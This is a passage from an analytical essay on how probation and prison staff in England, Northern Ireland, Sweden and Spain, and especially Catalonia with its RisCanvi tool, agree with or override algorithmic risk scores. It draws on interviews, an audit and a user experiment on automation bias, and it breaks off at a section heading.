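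An officer worried about an inquiry would have good reason to include domestic violence and a more serious original charge, since leaving them out understates the risk and makes the officer look negligent. Inexperience and unread files, which Fitzgibbon and Green also mention, explain these omissions better than self-protection does. As many as five officers had supervised one person within six months, and the better assessments came from cases with one consistent officer. Some of the ratings may still have been defensive, but the files don't show whether an officer exaggerated a known risk or guessed high because she knew too little.

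*Fit for purpose* (Fitzgibbon, 2008) examined whether parole reports by probation officers in the community and in prisons helped to assess risk, and whether they were consistent with the OASys assessment in the same dossier. This is a useful check on quality, but a mismatch would only show that two documents written by staff were inconsistent. It would not show that an officer had departed from a calculated score, or why.

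*Recent Developments in Probation Practice* (Fitzgibbon, 2008), a doctoral thesis, brings together the OASys and parole work. Fitzgibbon, a former probation officer, argues that risk procedures were turning skilled practitioners into operators of routine assessments. She relied mainly on policy documents and the content of OASys reports, and acknowledges the limits of that kind of research. Her argument fits poorly with the claim that officers were protecting themselves, because someone who fills in boxes without seeing the whole case isn't carefully choosing the safest level. Both habits could exist in the same office, though.

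*Risk assessment in parole decisions*, a study of 100 life-sentence prisoners in England and Wales, found that parole decisions were related to professionals' recommendations, particularly those of the probation officer outside the prison. The recommendations were related to the more subjective parts of the risk tools. These are associations, and the parole board may have agreed with the officers because it saw the same facts. Still, they suggest that an officer's caution could affect both the score on a subjective item and the recommendation, without anyone recording a disagreement with the tool.

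A rough check against older national figures suggests that high-profile inquiries into serious further offences did not lead officers to rate many more people as high risk. The inspectorate published such inquiries in 2006, and Moore's collection records a rise in high and very high ratings between 2005 and 2008, but changes in the caseload account for nearly all of that rise. The inquiries could still have led officers to move people from low to medium, which a count of high ratings wouldn't reveal.

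An experiment could separate the motives more clearly. Researchers could give officers the same written case and tell a random half that a panel would examine any missed offence, and the rest that it would examine missed offences and unnecessary restrictions equally closely. Each officer would choose a risk level and privately estimate the percentage chance of reoffending. If the two groups' estimates matched but the first group chose higher risk levels, that would be strong evidence of defensive practice.

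### A manslaughter case in Northern Ireland

In *From the High, Hard Ground of Theory to the Swampy Lowlands*, McAnallen (2018), a probation officer in Northern Ireland, describes a case in which the decision went against all the pressure. Her service uses one tool for the likelihood of general reoffending and a separate structured assessment, the RA1, for the risk of serious harm. No calculated score determines the risk of serious harm. If the officer thinks that someone may meet the threshold, a meeting that includes a psychology representative and the investigating police decides whether they do.

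The man, whom she calls Jim, had pleaded guilty to manslaughter after a sustained group assault. He was young and unemployed, misused drugs or alcohol, and acted impulsively. He had also tried to thwart the police investigation, and his exact role remained in dispute. But his criminal record was limited, with one conviction for common assault and no pattern of violence. McAnallen believed his regret was real, and a psychologist's report supported her reading of his attitude to the offence. She knew he had every reason to make a good impression.

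After long discussion, the meeting decided unanimously that Jim did not meet the threshold. The opposite finding would have allowed the court to impose a longer sentence to protect the public. One critic told McAnallen that the assessment gave too little weight to the effect of the death on the victim's family. Because of the publicity around the case, a colleague also had to check the report, which included discussing what would happen if Jim reoffended. The court accepted the assessment, and the case drew further media coverage.

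This is good evidence that staff can reach an unpopular decision even when they know it could damage their reputations. But it is a single case, chosen because it was McAnallen's most memorable, and she prepared the assessment herself. She does not claim that the outcome proved the decision right. She writes that Jim could still cause serious harm and that another officer might have reached a different conclusion.

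Two features of the Northern Irish process probably made the decision easier. First, the meeting spread responsibility, so no single officer would have had to answer for a mistake. Second, the courts examine errors that overstate risk. In a 2016 case that McAnallen cites, the Court of Appeal held that a finding of harm must be "convincingly established" if it is to lengthen a prison sentence. An officer could therefore have had to defend overstating the risk as well as understating it, which made unnecessary restriction more likely to be noticed than it usually is.

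McAnallen also reports the objection that defensible decision-making is a way for services to protect themselves. She partly accepts this, and calls defensible decision-making a "necessary lifejacket" for officers working with incomplete knowledge and fallible tools. That seems fair, because a reasoned record protects an officer who declines to raise a risk level as much as one who raises it, provided that reviewers judge the decision on what the officer knew at the time.

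### Swedish officers who left the tools unused

An officer can also avoid a conflict with a score by not scoring the person at all. Persson and Svensson (2011), in *Signs of resistance*, studied 1,320 pre-sentence reports, which Swedish probation officers write to help courts choose a sentence. They also held six focus groups and interviewed 18 officers in 2009–10. The prison and probation service strongly recommended standardised risk tools but did not require them, and officers had used such a tool in only 3–4% of the reports.

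Opposition to the tools cannot explain most of this, because about two-thirds of the officers interviewed were neutral or positive about assessing risk. Among the remaining third, some doubted that anyone could predict human behaviour, and others thought the tools gave too much weight to the past and too little to a person's ability to change. Officers also complained about short deadlines, rising caseloads and poor training.

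Some officers feared that labelling an accused person a risk would strengthen a criminal identity before the court had decided whether the person was guilty. They were worried about the harm of an unnecessarily high rating, an error that English officers seldom have to answer for. Their concern suggests that a tendency towards cautious, higher ratings isn't inherent in probation work. However, the study doesn't compare the officers' judgements with scores, so it can't show that they tended to rate risk lower.

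Persson and Svensson found that officers often turned "risk" into "need" and wrote about housing, family and work instead of the chance of reoffending. They treat this as resistance, whether or not the officers intended it, a definition so broad that it would include an officer who was short of time. They also warn against reading too much into non-compliance, because some officers who strongly opposed the new instructions saw them only as a standard form that restricted their writing and had not noticed the shift towards risk. Persson and Svensson's later article on Swedish pre-sentence reports, *Shades of professionalism* (2012), likewise found that officers concentrated on needs and social circumstances, contrary to the guidelines.

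The fieldwork is more than 15 years old and describes advice to courts, where an officer may meet the person only briefly. Some of the more experienced officers had suspicions about a person's lifestyle or attitudes that came from "gut feeling". They could not substantiate these suspicions and had no good way to put them in the report. A form with a space for reasons may not solve this problem. An English officer with the same feeling can raise the harm level, but she has to give a defensible written reason, which may not be the one that persuaded her.

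## Catalonia: staff validation of RisCanvi risk levels

Prison staff in Catalonia can replace the risk level calculated by RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan) with their own. Officers in England and Wales can also depart from a calculated score, but there the score stays on the record. RisCanvi gives each prisoner a separate level for self-harm, violence in prison, general reoffending, violent reoffending, and breaking the terms of the sentence, for example by failing to return from leave.

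Alemán Aróstegui's *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how staff use RisCanvi. She held 20 interviews between June and October 2022. Ten were with current or recent members of the assessment teams at two prisons, and the rest were with officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. She did not aim for a representative sample, so her findings show what happens in some teams but not how common it is.

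### From the interview to a calculated level

RisCanvi has a short form and a full form. On the short form, staff mark ten factors as present or absent, and the result is low or high risk. On the full form, they mark 43 factors as present, absent or uncertain, and the result is low, medium or high risk. Anyone rated high on the short form goes on to the full form, and people whose main offence was violent start with the full form.

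Four professionals divide the 43 factors between them. The psychologist covers 14, the jurist (a lawyer on the prison staff) 13, and the educator and the social worker eight each. They use interviews, files, and what prison officers or relatives tell them. Several told Alemán Aróstegui that they always interview the person for the first assessment but not always for later ones.

For each factor, the professional responsible writes a short factual statement, known as the evidence. The official manual says the team should then decide together, led by a validator, whether the evidence means that the factor is present. The validator is usually a manager and has special accreditation. One of the two validators in the study said she did this alone because she had no time to do it with the team, and all but one of the professionals described the same practice. The exception was a jurist whose team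 met and went through the factors together, using a projector.

The validator who codes the answers may never have spoken to the prisoner at length. Both validators, a psychologist and a jurist, also found it easier to code factors from their own profession. Under the manual's procedure, the other specialists would have been present.

Staff exercise discretion before the validator sees the file. Nearly all the professionals found some factors ambiguous. When a prisoner moved to a new team, that team sometimes rewrote the evidence because it understood a factor differently, although nothing about the prisoner had changed. Two of the professionals said staff sometimes worded evidence to make a milder coding more likely, and one mentioned drug use and past misconduct as examples. Such disagreements never reach the override stage because staff settle them before the formula runs.

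### How one answer can change the level

Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, includes a worked example of how a small change can alter a risk level. It uses the short form's calculation for violence in prison, which adds up points for legal status and four of the ten factors. A total below 5 is low risk. The prisoner has a conviction, a history of violence and a lack of money. The last column below shows the result if the validator also decided that he had a drug or alcohol problem.

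| Item | Points if it applies | Audit's example | Same man, drug problem coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted, not awaiting trial | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Problems with conduct in prison | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems with drugs or alcohol | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 2 | 5 |
| Level | | Low | High |

A convicted prisoner reaches the cut-off with any three of the four factors, and someone awaiting trial needs only two. If the man in the example were awaiting trial and had no drug problem, he would score 5.

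Suppose a validator thinks a man rated "low" is more dangerous than his rating suggests, and his file mentions that he used to smoke cannabis at weekends. She can raise the level to "high" by overriding it and giving her reasons, or by recording the cannabis use as a problem, which changes the algorithm's result. The second method doesn't count as an override, so the records show her in full agreement with the algorithm.

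One of the validators told Alemán Aróstegui that she works in roughly this order when she disagrees with a level. She first checks the evidence and the coding to see whether a change there would alter the result, and she overrides the level only if it would not. Some of those changes will correct real mistakes. But because she looks for mistakes when she dislikes the result, errors that produce a level she agrees with are more likely to remain. The Catalan rehabilitation service, which supervises the tool, wants staff to change the level directly rather than adjust the answers to obtain a different one.

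Staff would find it harder to manipulate the result of the full form. For self-harm, violence in prison and violent reoffending, the formula adds points that experts chose in 2010. For general reoffending and breaking the sentence, it uses weights that the audit assumes came from a statistical analysis of past cases. A psychologist told Alemán Aróstegui that staff do not know how the factors are weighted. They can guess that recording a drug problem will not lower a risk level, but they cannot guess whether it will be enough to raise one.

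### What a validator confirms

Validating an assessment means confirming that staff followed the procedure and used relevant, objective information. The validator can therefore approve a well-prepared assessment without forming her own view of the prisoner's risk. The manual separately allows the team to correct a calculated level but does not specify the grounds or procedure for doing so. Officials told Alemán Aróstegui that professional judgement should always take priority over RisCanvi and that a team should change any level it thinks is wrong, by consensus and with reasons.

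The two validators used this power very differently. One said she often changed levels. She lowered them when she thought unchangeable facts, such as criminal history, counted for too much. She raised them for some people convicted of sexual offences, whose levels tended to be low, so that the team could include an intensive programme in their treatment plans. Such an override may reflect the aim of providing access to treatment more than the person's chance of reoffending.

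The other validator seldom changed a level and had never lowered one. When the calculated risk of self-harm was high but the team did not believe it, she left it unchanged. Ansbro found a similar reluctance in England to go below high scores, but a single Catalan validator is very weak evidence of a pattern.

Most of the other team members said that levels rarely changed, and some said they never did. Yet all of them sometimes disagreed with the result. An educator complained that the team had enough work already and should not spend more time at the computer than in the yard. Others reasoned that if the answers were right, they had no grounds for changing the level the formula calculated from them. One jurist said her team explained in its report that old facts had pushed the level up but did not change the level, so a count of overrides would miss the team's disagreement.

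### "95% of cases, if not more"

Jordi Camps, the head of the rehabilitation service, said that RisCanvi's result matched the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". He was quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, published about eleven years after the tool was introduced. Camps also said that about 750 people worked with RisCanvi every day, about 100 of them as validators.

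Camps gave the figure to a journalist, and the article does not include a dataset, period or number of assessments to support it. It also does not specify whether the remaining 5% went up or down. Validators see the calculated level before they decide whether to keep it, and many have coded the answers themselves. The figure therefore estimates how often they left a displayed level unchanged, not how often they would have chosen that level on their own.

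It is also unclear what Camps meant by a "case". Each assessment now produces five risk levels. If a case is a whole assessment, staff changed something in about 5% of assessments. If it is a single level, staff could have changed something in as many as 25% of assessments, provided each change was in a different one.

Even the prison administration does not seem to consider such high agreement ideal. An official in the classification service, which decides prisoners' security regimes and approves short periods of leave, told Alemán Aróstegui that teams corrected risk levels less often than they should. The validator who often made changes said she was doing so more and more because the result now carried more weight in every decision. If other validators do the same, the agreement rate could fall as the algorithm becomes more influential.

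### How often the calculated level misses

Dribia Data Research found that most risk levels in assessments from 2010 to 2021 were low, for every type of risk and on both forms. Much of the agreement could therefore be due to chance, because any two raters who both use "low" most of the time will often agree.

The audit also tested how well a high risk level on the full form identified the people who later did what the form was meant to predict.

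| Risk on the full form | Rated high among those who did it | Rated high among those who did not | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 48.6% | 12.3% | 0.80 |
| Violence in prison | 56.1% | 21.5% | 0.75 |
| Breaking the sentence | 44.0% | 23.7% | 0.64 |
| General reoffending | 18.7% | 6.4% | 0.65 |
| Violent reoffending | 27.7% | 9.9% | 0.68 |

For the first three risks, the auditors checked prison records for an incident in the six months after each assessment. They tested the two kinds of reoffending on a much smaller group, people released in 2015 whom researchers followed until 2020. The formula for general reoffending did not exist in 2015, so the auditors calculated what it would have produced from the answers on file.

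On that test, the full form rated 81% of general reoffenders below high risk. The figure depends heavily on the auditors' decision to count medium as "not high". An official 2014 report, which AlgorithmWatch cites, counted medium as a positive prediction and found that the tool flagged 77% of the people who reoffended (its sensitivity). The AlgorithmWatch article mistakenly describes this as the share of flagged people who reoffended. In fact, more than four in five of those flagged did not reoffend. A validator who treats "medium" as a warning will therefore identify more reoffenders, but also raise more false alarms, than one who acts only on "high".

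If staff agreed with 95% of the formula's risk levels, they could correct only a small share of its misses. The audit's figures imply that about 325 of every 1,000 people in the test of the full form reoffended. The formula would rate 61 of them high and the other 264 low or medium. Changing 5% of the levels would mean changing 50, so even if every change raised a future reoffender to high, 214 would remain at low or medium.

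That calculation shows that requiring human validation can correct few of a formula's errors if validators almost always keep the result. It does not show that staff should have changed more levels, because they could not know who would reoffend, and more overrides might have made the predictions worse.

For the audit, Dribia Data Research tested the algorithm by rebuilding it from the official documents and comparing its own results with the recorded levels. The two differed in between 0.3% and 8% of assessments, depending on the form and the type of risk. The auditors suspected that differences in the software or the data were the cause. These percentages do not measure how often staff changed a level, which the auditors did not count.

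### From the risk level to a decision on leave

The assessment team recommends whether a prisoner should get leave or move to a more open regime, and the prison's treatment board votes on the recommendation. The prison director chairs the board, whose other members are managers and specialists. Depending on the decision, either the prison administration or a judge must then approve it.

Each prison has only one board. Pedrosa (2025), in *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión*, obtained figures showing that the Catalan boards made 6,645 decisions on classification and about 38,700 on leave in 2023, an average of 872 a week. These figures exclude decisions on transfers, treatment programmes and many other matters. Although some people came before a board several times in the year and not every decision needed a long discussion, Pedrosa doubts that boards can examine so many cases in depth. In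 some prisons, the staff who worked with the prisoner present the case, while in others only the coordinators for each specialism take part.

The workload cannot directly explain why validators agree with the algorithm, because these decisions are not about validating RisCanvi levels. But it makes a ready-made risk level more useful to people who must decide quickly about someone they may not know. It also affects how staff prepare the assessments. Staff told Alemán Aróstegui that a board will not grant leave or change someone's regime without a completed RisCanvi and may postpone the case until it has one. They said that, as a result, teams sometimes turn out assessments "like churros".

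A high risk level does not rule out leave. Most of the professionals said they could still recommend it if they had a plan for managing the risk, such as extra conditions. The administration sometimes approved a shorter leave than the team had proposed. An educator admitted that a high level "slows you down a bit", because if the leave went badly, people would call the team fools for ignoring it. In sexual offence cases, he said, he would not take the chance. He could recommend against leave without changing the risk level, so his caution would not appear in any override figure.

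Judges may interpret a risk level differently from the staff who report it. Teams normally include the level in their reports without explaining how they reached it. One jurist said that a report might give only "M-M-A-B-A", the Spanish initials for medium, medium, high, low and high. Of the three judges in the study, only one knew that staff could change a level. He reasoned that if a team recommended leave but had not lowered a high level, the level must deserve some weight. But the team may have left it unchanged because they thought it unimportant, and it then counts against the prisoner because nobody recorded their disagreement.

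### A killing at Mas d'Enric

In March 2024, a prisoner killed a woman who worked at Mas d'Enric, one of the two prisons where Alemán Aróstegui had interviewed staff. The Catalan justice minister told parliament that the prisoner's last RisCanvi assessment dated from 13 July 2023. The prison branch of the trade union CCOO objected in *RisCanvi i responsabilitats*, published on 15 April 2024, that assessments are valid for only six months, so this one had expired.

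The union added that the prison had punished the man in October 2023 for assaulting another prisoner. Under the protocol, an aggressive incident cancels an assessment even before the six months are over. The full form covers conflicts with other prisoners and disciplinary proceedings, so a new assessment would have had to take the assault into account. The assault might have raised his risk level for violence in prison, but the published facts are not enough to tell.

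According to CCOO, the minister had said that all the man's risk levels were low and that the killing was hard to foresee. The union called the calculation completely wrong. One killing cannot prove that, because some people correctly rated low risk will still be violent. The stronger criticism is that the assessment had expired. If the union's dates are right, the service was defending itself with a risk level that was no longer valid under its own rules.

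The union also claimed that the algorithm systematically takes precedence over professional judgement. It gave no figures, and its account of the killing mentions no one who judged the man dangerous but deferred to the algorithm. It was also demanding the minister's resignation and defending staff against blame. The interviews support a narrower claim. Most professionals said RisCanvi largely determined the treatment plan, and one psychologist found it very hard to challenge on treatment. For leave and classification, professionals generally described it as one consideration among several.

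The union also complained that there was no mechanism for auditing the algorithm. Dribia Data Research had completed an audit three months earlier, but it found that the code was not public and recommended accuracy reports at least every six months. Although the union was wrong that the algorithm had not been audited, its concern about the lack of routine checks was reasonable.

### Is automation bias the reason?

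Automation bias would explain the high agreement if validators accepted levels because a computer had produced them. A psychologist in Alemán Aróstegui's study described something close to this when she said that staff could not question a result they disagreed with, because "it's an algorithm, and you say: fine then". But she still disagreed with the result, which is closer to resignation than automation bias.

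Most of the other professionals thought the tool useful for organising information, but they too had doubts about it. They called its factors subjective and said the result could depend on who completed the form. The interviews are decent evidence that staff in these two prisons did not trust the tool blindly. However, they cannot rule out anchoring, which staff may not notice, and those who agreed to an interview may have been unusually critical.

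Some of the agreement is probably genuine. The team and the formula use the same facts, and the second validator said she seldom changed a level because she normally agreed with it. A prisoner with no history of violence, no drug problem and no trouble in custody will look low risk to almost anyone. Nobody has published how often validators would choose the same level if they had not yet seen the calculated one, so it is unknown how much of the agreement is genuine.

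Lack of time explains how staff code assessments better than it explains why they would leave the final level unchanged. The audit's data contain about 175,000 full and short assessments over 12 years, or nearly 15,000 a year. That is about three a week for each of Camps's 100 or so validators. Most validators also manage teams, and a full assessment involves 43 judgements, so it is easy to see why they code alone. Overriding a level they already believe is wrong should take much less time, though it requires written reasons, and the educator's complaint about paperwork suggests that even this puts some people off.

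Fear of blame should make validators keep high levels more readily than low ones, for the same reasons as in England. The validator who only raised levels fits this pattern, as does the educator who hesitated over leave. But fear does not explain well why validators agree with low levels, which make up most of the total. A frightened validator should raise more of them, unless she thought the algorithm's result would protect her in an inquiry. The interviews and Camps's figure predate the killing at Mas d'Enric, so they cannot show whether staff have since become more cautious.

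The agreement rate is near 95% probably because many cases are easy and low-risk, and because staff resolved some disagreements through their answers to the assessment items or did not think them worth recording. Automation bias may also contribute, but the rate would be much the same without it. An experiment that compares practitioners' predictions with and without the algorithm is a better test of automation bias.

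Dribia Data Research trained a model using Catboost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and recommended replacing the existing formulas with a model of this kind. The change could make disagreement easier. On cases kept back for testing, the AUC for self-harm rose from 0.80 to 0.89, but the gain for violent reoffending was much smaller. Camps had told AlgorithmWatch that an earlier study of machine learning found no significant improvement.

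The new model could also show staff which answers had raised or lowered a particular prisoner's level. A validator could then see, for example, that a high level was based mainly on an offence committed at 19, and decide whether that still justified the level. But she might find the explanation so convincing that she stopped looking for facts the model had left out. The audit only recommends the new model and is not evidence that Catalan prisons have adopted it. If they adopt it, neither Camps's 95% nor the error rates above will apply to it.

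## An experiment with RisCanvi: predictions with and without the algorithm

When a Catalan validator keeps a calculated risk level, nobody can tell what she would have chosen without it. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking participants for their own estimate before showing them an algorithm's estimate and letting them change their answer. The experiment ran online between December 2020 and July 2021. Of its 609 participants, 39 were professionals recruited through the Justice Department of Catalonia.

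### How the experiment worked

The experiment used a new version of RisCanvi, not the one in Catalan prisons. The researchers kept the 23 factors in the prisons' formula for violent reoffending and also included age, gender and nationality. They replaced the experts' points with weights calculated by logistic regression from the records of 597 people released between 2010 and 2013. The AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.76.

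Some of the new weights would surprise an experienced validator. A violent main offence lowered the new estimate, and so did an alcohol problem, which adds three points under the prisons' formula. Reversals like these can easily occur when factors overlap and the weights are estimated from only 597 records.

Each participant began with three practice cases and learned after each one whether the person had gone back to prison. They then assessed 11 test cases in random order, without feedback. For each case, they read the answers to the 23 factors, used a slider to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years, and picked the three factors that had mattered most. The next screen showed the algorithm's estimate beside their own, which they could now change. Some of the online participants formed a control group and never saw the algorithm's estimate.

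To protect privacy, the researchers built each case by mixing the answers of similar prisoners. Three of the 11 cases counted as people who had returned to prison and eight as people who had not. The researchers deliberately included cases that the algorithm got wrong, but they didn't falsify any of its estimates. Their tally of the algorithm's errors is unreliable because it adds up to 12 cases instead of 11, and an algorithm with those errors could not have an AUC above 0.56, whereas the paper reports 0.75 for this set.

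Most participants also had to predict a different outcome from the algorithm. The algorithm estimated the chance of returning to prison for a violent crime, but these participants, including the first 25 professionals, estimated the chance of arrest for any new crime. Only the third group of online participants and the last 14 professionals were asked about the same outcome as the algorithm.

### Accuracy before and after help

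The online participants lived in Catalonia and signed up through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The others were data scientists, criminology students and the 39 professionals, who worked in fields such as psychology, criminology and social work. Some participants saw and gave estimates as percentages, and others used a score from 0 to 10 that compared the person with other prisoners. The table gives the average AUC for each group.

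| Group | People | Control group, no algorithm | Percentage scale, before → after | 0–10 scale, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, first round | 247 | 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.61 | not used |
| Online, second round | 146 | 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Online, third round | 148 | 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Data science students | 14 | none | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Data science professionals | 11 | none | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
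| Criminology students | 4 | none | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 25 | none | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Justice professionals, later group | 14 | none | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

The first online round used a slightly different set of cases, on which the algorithm's AUC was only 0.61. Some participants in that round saw the risk only in words, and their AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.62.

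These figures rest on only 24 pairs, each matching one of the three people who returned to prison with one of the eight who did not. On the percentage scale, the first group of professionals ranked about 15 pairs correctly before the algorithm's help and between 18 and 19 afterwards. The algorithm alone ranked 18 correctly, about as many as the professionals did with its help.

On the percentage scale, the improvement was statistically significant for online participants in the second round (p < 0.05) and for the first specialists (p = 0.019). However, those 36 specialists included data scientists and students, and the paper reports no separate test for the 25 professionals. The later professionals had a larger average gain on the same scale, but only six of them used it, and the gain was not significant (p = 0.076). On the 0–10 scale, neither specialist group's gain was significant.

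The online control groups raise doubts about how much the algorithm helped. In the second round, people who knew they would see an estimate started at 0.58 and reached 0.665, while people who never saw one scored 0.652. The gain is 0.08 over the participants' own first answers but about 0.01 over the control group. The third round shows the same pattern. Portela and colleagues suggest that people may have made less effort with a first answer they expected to revise. The comparison is rough because the control groups in these rounds had only 17 people each. The professionals had no control group, so some of their improvement could also be due to careless first answers.

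The evidence that professionals predict better than the public is also weak. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) published an earlier version of the paper under the same title, without the third online round or the last 14 professionals. It reported that the specialists were more accurate than online participants. Almost all of the 14 professionals who joined later had used risk tools more than once, yet their first estimates were barely better than chance. The 2024 paper attributes this to noise in a small sample, which is plausible, but the good results also come from small samples. The first estimates of the first 25 professionals scored 0.64, no better than those of the online control groups.

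### Estimates that were too high

Portela and colleagues also report the Brier score, which reflects the size of the estimates as well as their ranking. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and what happened, counting a return to prison as 1 and no return as 0. A lower score is better. Three of the 11 people returned, so someone who gave every case a 27% chance of returning would have scored about 0.20.

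On the percentage scale, the first group of professionals scored 0.236 before seeing the algorithm's estimate and 0.191 after. The later group scored 0.270 before and 0.221 after. Before seeing the estimate, both groups would have done better by giving everyone 27%, although they had no way of knowing that figure.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that both experts and the public overestimate the risk of reoffending, and the scores fit that claim. The broader question about arrest does not seem to explain the high estimates, because online participants who had the narrower question scored almost the same (0.263 against 0.265 before help). However, the researchers chose the 11 cases partly for their difficulty, so people may overestimate less across an ordinary caseload.

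### How often people changed their answers

Domain experts (professionals and criminology students) revised 37% of their estimates after seeing the algorithm's. Online participants revised 26% and data scientists 13%. The paper also gives an overall rate of 20%, which cannot be an average of these groups because most participants were online. The 37% includes cases where the expert and the algorithm already agreed, so experts probably moved toward the algorithm's estimate in a larger share of the cases where they disagreed.

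The paper shows the size of these changes only in charts. In the focus groups, data scientists said they moved halfway to the algorithm's estimate. Domain experts said they sometimes did the same but kept their first answer when they felt sure of it. Seeing the estimate hardly affected anyone's confidence, with the domain experts' average going from 3.47 to 3.52 out of 5.

Unlike a field agreement rate, the 37% measures how often people changed their minds. It is good evidence that people who do this work will change a judgement because of an algorithm's prediction, since nothing else about the case had changed. It is also evidence against their following an algorithm automatically, because they left most of their estimates unchanged.

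That result is not directly comparable with the 95% agreement that the head of the Catalan rehabilitation service reported, because the default was different. Participants in the experiment kept their own estimate unless they changed it, whereas validators in Catalan prisons keep the algorithm's level unless they change it. People in both settings mostly stayed with the default, so some of the difference between the two figures may come from the design of the screen.

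Participants' initial estimates also moved closer to the algorithm's as the experiment went on, even though they made each one before seeing the algorithm's estimate for that case. They had apparently learned what sort of number to expect. The cases came in random order, so easier cases at the end cannot explain the change. A validator who has seen hundreds of RisCanvi results has had far more opportunity to learn the same habit, and an experiment that records her judgement first would count what she learned from the algorithm as her own view.

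Ideally, people would move towards the algorithm when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Portela and colleagues compared cases in which the algorithm had estimated the risk too low, about right or too high, and found that this affected participants' revisions less than how far they had got through the experiment. Although that looks like automation bias, participants had little chance of spotting an error because they had the same 23 answers that the algorithm used. A man with a low estimate who later returned to prison may have looked low risk to everyone.

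### When professionals would use the algorithm

Thirteen participants joined focus groups afterwards. Six worked with the Justice Department, most of them as psychologists; three were data scientists, and four were criminology students.

All participants thought an algorithm's estimate was useful for checking their own. Many admitted to rushing through the first few cases, and said they slowed down and reconsidered when the algorithm's estimate was far from theirs. That is a good use for a score, but an agreement rate would not show it if someone reconsidered and kept their first answer. Domain experts also thought the algorithm could help train new colleagues to write assessments.

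None of the professionals wanted the algorithm to decide alone. In the survey, 48% of domain experts preferred a system that suggests one option and lets the expert choose another, which is roughly how RisCanvi works. Another 38% wanted several suggestions, with the expert setting the level. The paper states that people who saw the algorithm wanted less automation by the end, but the average preference of the 14 later professionals rose from 3.0 to about 3.4 on the five-point scale.

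The professionals complained mainly about the answers that went into the estimate. They said a choice of yes, maybe or no did not describe real prisoners, and they missed being able to question or discuss an answer. Some told the researchers that in their own work they offset a high answer on one item with a lower one on another, so the final score matched what they thought appropriate. One of the validators in Alemán Aróstegui's study described a similar habit. The experiment fixed the answers in advance, which removed the stage where these professionals say they exercise some of their discretion.

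The psychologists worried that judges might set aside a professional's report in favour of the tool's result. A participant in the students' group said of responsibility, "The decision you make is yours, it is yours with your biases and everything". Participants also feared that an algorithm trained on old data would repeat outdated prejudices, and domain experts expected frequent updates.

The domain experts considered any risk above 30% high and thought a risk above 50% would be hard to reduce through treatment, whereas some data scientists did not consider even 50% high. Staff who are shown a percentage instead of a risk level may therefore disagree about what the percentage means. The domain experts also thought very low estimates were unrealistic because, in their view, almost anyone could commit a crime at some point. This belief could help explain why their own estimates were too high.

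### How far the results apply to prison work

Participants had only a list of 23 answers. Most finished the survey, which included 14 cases and several questionnaires, in under 20 minutes. Prison staff can also interview the prisoner and read the file. This extra information may give them better reasons to reject a score, or more confidence in bad reasons.

Earlier laboratory work also left out information that professionals use in practice. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, online participants predicted reoffending better than COMPAS, a risk tool used in the United States. Portela and colleagues point out that those participants learned the outcome after every case, and that people did worse than the algorithm in a later study without this feedback. Farid told Scientific American that judges, parole boards and probation officers gather a lot of information about people over the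 years and use it in their decisions. The Catalan experiment recruited relevant professionals but did not give them this kind of information.

Online participants could earn a £1 bonus for accurate predictions, but no participant faced an inquiry after a low estimate or had to explain a high one to a prisoner. The experiment therefore cannot show how fear of blame affects the use of a score. Some professionals also believed they were seeing the real RisCanvi, although the introduction had told them otherwise, so their reactions may partly reflect years of experience with a different formula.

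How much people gain from an algorithm also depends on its quality. Singh and Castillo tested the RisCanvi model now in use on 1,881 people released in 2019 and found that it missed 84% of those who returned to prison within five years. Returning to prison is a broader outcome than violent reoffending, so the figure does not apply directly to the formula that the experiment replaced. Still, staff who moved their predictions closer to such a model's would often be dropping a justified concern.

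Singh and Castillo also built 78 new models of similar accuracy. Two chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. The models differed mostly in borderline cases. In those cases, an equally accurate model might have matched the professional's judgment, so keeping her own view is more reasonable than it looks.

The experiment also never showed anyone the algorithm's estimate first, although validators see it first. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis via Crowdsourcing Studies* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) compared online participants in the United States who saw the estimate at once with others who had to give a provisional answer beforehand. Running the same comparison with Catalan validators would show whether the score influences them more when they see it first.

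We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 with probation or prison staff, and none that showed staff deliberately wrong scores. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* had non-experts decide on parole with and without a recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which included a recidivism task, also counted how often people who never saw the recommendations agreed with the wrong ones. The same count with prison staff would show how many would have made the mistake without the score.

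## Spanish prison leave decisions and the Table of Risk Variables

Central government runs most Spanish prisons outside Catalonia. When a prisoner there asks for temporary leave of up to seven days, staff complete the Table of Risk Variables (Tabla de Variables de Riesgo, or TVR), an actuarial tool much older than RisCanvi. RisCanvi rates most Catalan prisoners as low risk, whereas almost every possible set of answers on the TVR produces a high-risk score. The score stays on the record whatever staff decide, so recommending leave despite a high score is a departure from the score rather than an override of it.

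Leave often leads to earlier release. *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR* (Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho, 2024) cites research in which 56.5% of prisoners who had been on leave later moved to open conditions or parole, compared with 10% of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because prisoners who seem safe enough for leave also seem safe enough for open conditions or parole.

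### A formula from 1993

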